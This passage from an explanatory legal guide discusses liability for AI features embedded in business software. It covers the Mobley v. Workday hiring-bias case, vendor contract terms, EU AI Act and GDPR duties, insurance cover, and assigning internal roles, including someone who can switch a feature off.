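In *Mobley v. Workday*, the claimants have sued the vendor but not its customers. Workday sells personnel software with features that help employers screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

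US discrimination law applies to employers, and Workday wasn't his employer. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of one. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that Workday could be such an agent if employers had given it the job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward.

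Lin had tested Workday's position at the hearing with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. The employers can't be liable for intentional discrimination, because they didn't intend to discriminate. If the statutes don't cover the vendor either, apparently nobody is liable. Lin concluded that the word "agent" exists to close this gap.

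She also limited the theory. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same goes for the company whose email program delivers the rejection. Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had meant to discriminate. She let his claim proceed that its tools had a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantaged protected groups, whether or not anyone intended it.

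A possible weakness of the theory is that an agent normally works under its principal's control, and employers can't inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang replies in *Algorithm as Agent* that employers keep a right of control because they can reconfigure or disable features, audit the results, override individual decisions and end the contract. That is persuasive where the employer has those powers, but an employer that could have switched the feature off will also find it hard to blame the vendor for everything.

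Lin let the age claim go forward in May 2025 as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard for this as a "low bar". In 2026 the case has moved on several points:

- In a ruling reported by HR Dive, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants. She later refused to let Workday appeal at once on the age claim, according to Mealey's, in *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).
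- On 29 May another judge ruled that Workday needn't hand over its bias-testing data or its customers' applicant data.
- On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that a vendor acting as an employer's agent there can be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable.
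- On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider class actions that the applicants want. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. In *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a Workday spokesperson told ITPro that the company's tools don't make hiring decisions and that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process".

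The arguments in the November filings depend partly on which features employers had switched on. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that 112 of the employers in question had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from both groups. The similar outcomes are weaker evidence than they seem, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. But the filings show why a dated inventory of features is useful, since an employer that can prove a feature was off when somebody applied can easily answer any claim about that feature.

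The case wouldn't help the furniture shop or its customer, because its legal theory depends on how employment statutes define an employer. It could matter more for AI office assistants. If a manager asks one to rank 80 CVs, the assistant does more than a spreadsheet would, but its vendor may never have offered it for hiring. Lin's ruling doesn't settle whether that vendor would be liable. The manager's own firm could be liable either way, and Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since 1 October Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

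### What the contract gives and withholds

The shop's chance of recovering money from its vendor depends mostly on their contract. Business software contracts usually make the customer responsible for checking AI output, include no guarantee of its accuracy, and cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees.

Suppose the shop pays the vendor €12,000 a year and finds that 80 customers received the same wrong answer, at an average cost of €300 each, or €24,000 in total. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the shop would bear at least €12,000 of that, even if it could show that the vendor broke the contract.

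Indemnities, which are promises to cover claims by outsiders, cover less than they seem to. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over Copilot's output, provided they had used the product's built-in filters. A promise like that doesn't help a shop whose AI told a customer the wrong return period. Buyers told that a vendor "indemnifies AI output" should ask which claims the vendor will cover.

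Terms on customer data mostly favour the customer, but they can also lead claimants and regulators to ask the customer for records that the vendor stores. CDF Labor Law (2026) quotes Workday's agreement, which says the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content". The court relied on this in May when it decided that Workday didn't control the applicants' data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, add that some subpoenaed customers had told the claimants to get the data from Workday. A firm should therefore expect to receive such requests itself.

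The same ruling affects what buyers can learn about a product. Workday had said in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias, but it could withhold the data from the applicants because its lawyers had selected that data and used the tests to give legal advice. Maatman and colleagues recommend that companies arrange their testing this way. That is good advice for a possible defendant, but a buyer may hear that tests exist and never see the results, so the time to ask for them is before signing.

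In Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the lawyer Adam Brown tells employers to review vendors' representations, warranties, indemnities, audit rights and compliance obligations. For an embedded AI feature, the requests might look like this:

| Term | What to expect | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for output | The customer must check it | The checker's catch rate and false alarm rate, and how the vendor measured them |
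| Indemnity | Copyright claims, with conditions | Cover for data leaks that the vendor's own flaws cause |
| Customer data | The customer owns it | No training on it; a deletion date for each model supplier |
| New models and subprocessors | A notice in the console or on a web page | Notice by email, with new models off until the customer accepts them |
| Liability cap | About a year's fees | A higher cap for data breaches |
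| Evidence | Standard logs | Help with investigations, including what the vendor's own servers recorded |

A small customer of Microsoft, Google or Salesforce should assume that the disclaimer and the cap are fixed. A large customer can sometimes negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, and a smaller vendor may agree to more because it needs the sale. Vendors share documents more readily than they accept liability, so even a small firm should ask for test results and a subprocessor list.

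If the vendor won't change a contract term, the firm can change how it uses the feature. The shop could have software insert the return period from a single record, which would have prevented the error and needs no negotiation.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gives separate duties to providers, who put an AI system on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one in their work. The vendor is the provider of the shop's help desk feature, and the shop is the deployer. The model supplier has its own duties for general-purpose models. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act covers providers who sell in the EU even if they are based elsewhere, such as in the United States.

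Answering questions about tables isn't a high-risk use. Under the Act, the main duty here falls on the provider, which must design the system so that customers know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, notes that this year's amendments did not postpone that duty.

Whether an embedded feature is high-risk depends more on its intended use than on the product it comes in. The Act's high-risk list includes employment uses such as screening applicants and deciding on promotion or dismissal. It therefore covers a feature built to rank job applicants, but not an assistant that summarises contracts. The Act makes exceptions for minor tasks, such as preparatory work, but not for systems that profile people.

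Firms can also take on the provider's duties by accident. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. If a personnel manager uses an agent-building tool to make a CV screener, her employer may become the provider of a high-risk system.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its high-risk rules, which had been due in August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the day the amendment took effect. According to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those "embedded in products".

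The word "embedded" is misleading for readers who are thinking of Word or Workday. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the later date, August 2028, is for AI used as a safety component in products covered by EU product law, such as machinery. AI that screens job applicants falls under the December 2027 date even if it is part of a larger software package, so a personnel department that planned for August 2028 would be eight months late.

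From then on, Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can override them, stop them and understand their limits. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A deployer would struggle to show that it complied if its reviewer had 53 seconds per case and no power to stop the system.

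Deployers must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is 181 to 184 days, so a firm that used Copilot in a high-risk way and relied on its default retention period of 180 days would fall just short.

The high-risk rules would apply during the last two years of a three-year contract signed this month. A firm buying recruitment software now should therefore ask the vendor, while it can still choose another product, to commit to meeting the provider's duties by December 2027.

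US state laws such as California's SB 53 require frontier developers, the companies that build the most powerful models, to publish safety plans and report serious safety incidents, but they don't specify who compensates a customer for a wrong reply.

### Data protection

Data-protection law already applies to any of these features that handle personal data, as a help desk does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the shop is the controller, because it decides why and how to use its customers' data. The vendor is its processor, and the model supplier is usually a subprocessor.

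Article 28 requires a written contract that binds the vendor to follow the shop's instructions. The vendor can't add a subprocessor without the shop's permission. Most vendors get general permission in advance, then must announce each new subprocessor and give customers a chance to object. With a large vendor, objecting usually means turning the feature off or leaving, which is why the notices about Anthropic mattered.

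The vendor remains fully liable to the shop if its subprocessor fails to protect the data. So the shop is in a stronger position against the vendor when the model supplier leaks a customer's address than when the model gets the return period wrong. But the shop still has to answer to the customer and the regulator for its choice of vendor and its own settings. It must also assess the risks in advance if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to the people concerned.

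The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they seriously affect someone. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case that a credit agency makes such a decision when it produces a score that a bank relies on heavily. The reasoning resembles Lin's in *Mobley*, since the company that supplies the score can't avoid the rules just because its customer makes the final decision. A firm that uses AI scores to choose whom to interview should assume that the rule still applies even if a person quickly approves each result.

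### Whether insurance pays

Some insurers now exclude generative AI from their cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion applies only if the insurer has added it to a firm's policy, so the availability of these exclusions doesn't show how many firms have lost cover.

A policy without an exclusion may still not cover the loss. General liability policies mainly cover injury, damaged property and some advertising claims. A customer's loss on a table is purely financial and would more likely fall under professional liability insurance, if the shop has any. The single claim for €1,200 may also be smaller than the excess, the part of each loss that the shop pays itself. If the policy treats the 80 customers as 80 separate claims, the shop could lose €24,000 and recover nothing.

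The shop should ask its broker in writing whether the policy covers a financial loss from an AI reply that no employee read, and whether repeated errors from one cause count as one claim. It should also check what it told the insurer about its controls. If it said that staff review all replies and they don't, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim.

### Who does what inside the firm

Most of what the shop can still influence is inside the shop. Each feature in the inventory needs four named people, each with a deputy:

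| Role | Before the feature goes live | After a serious error |
|---|---|---|
| Feature owner | Decides which replies may go out unread; keeps the source documents current; sets the acceptable number of errors | Finds everyone who received the same answer; corrects the source |
| Security | Limits what the feature can read and send; tests the logs | Saves the records; checks whether hostile text caused the error |
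| Legal | Records the cap, the notice terms and the AI Act category; checks the insurance | Decides what to offer customers; notifies the vendor, the insurer and, if necessary, the regulator |
| Switch holder | Practises switching the feature off; learns what else stops working | Switches it off without waiting for the investigation |

In a small firm, one person may have to do several of these jobs, but an owner whose results depend on fast replies shouldn't be the only person who can switch the feature off. Whoever can switch it off needs written permission to do so on suspicion and a promise that they won't be penalized for a false alarm.

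She also needs to be able to turn off individual functions. She will hesitate if she has to shut down the whole help desk, but if she can stop only the automatic replies about returns, a false alarm just means a few hours of slower answers.

In the shop's case she would do that as soon as the customer produced the email. Security would save the retrieval record, which leads to the old help page, and the owner would delete the page and search for other replies that promised 60 days. Legal would then choose whether to honour the promise to all 80 customers, at a cost of about €24,000, or contest each claim as it arrived. Honouring the promise looks cheaper once staff time is included. Air Canada resisted Moffatt's claim for fifteen months and was then ordered to pay C$812.02.
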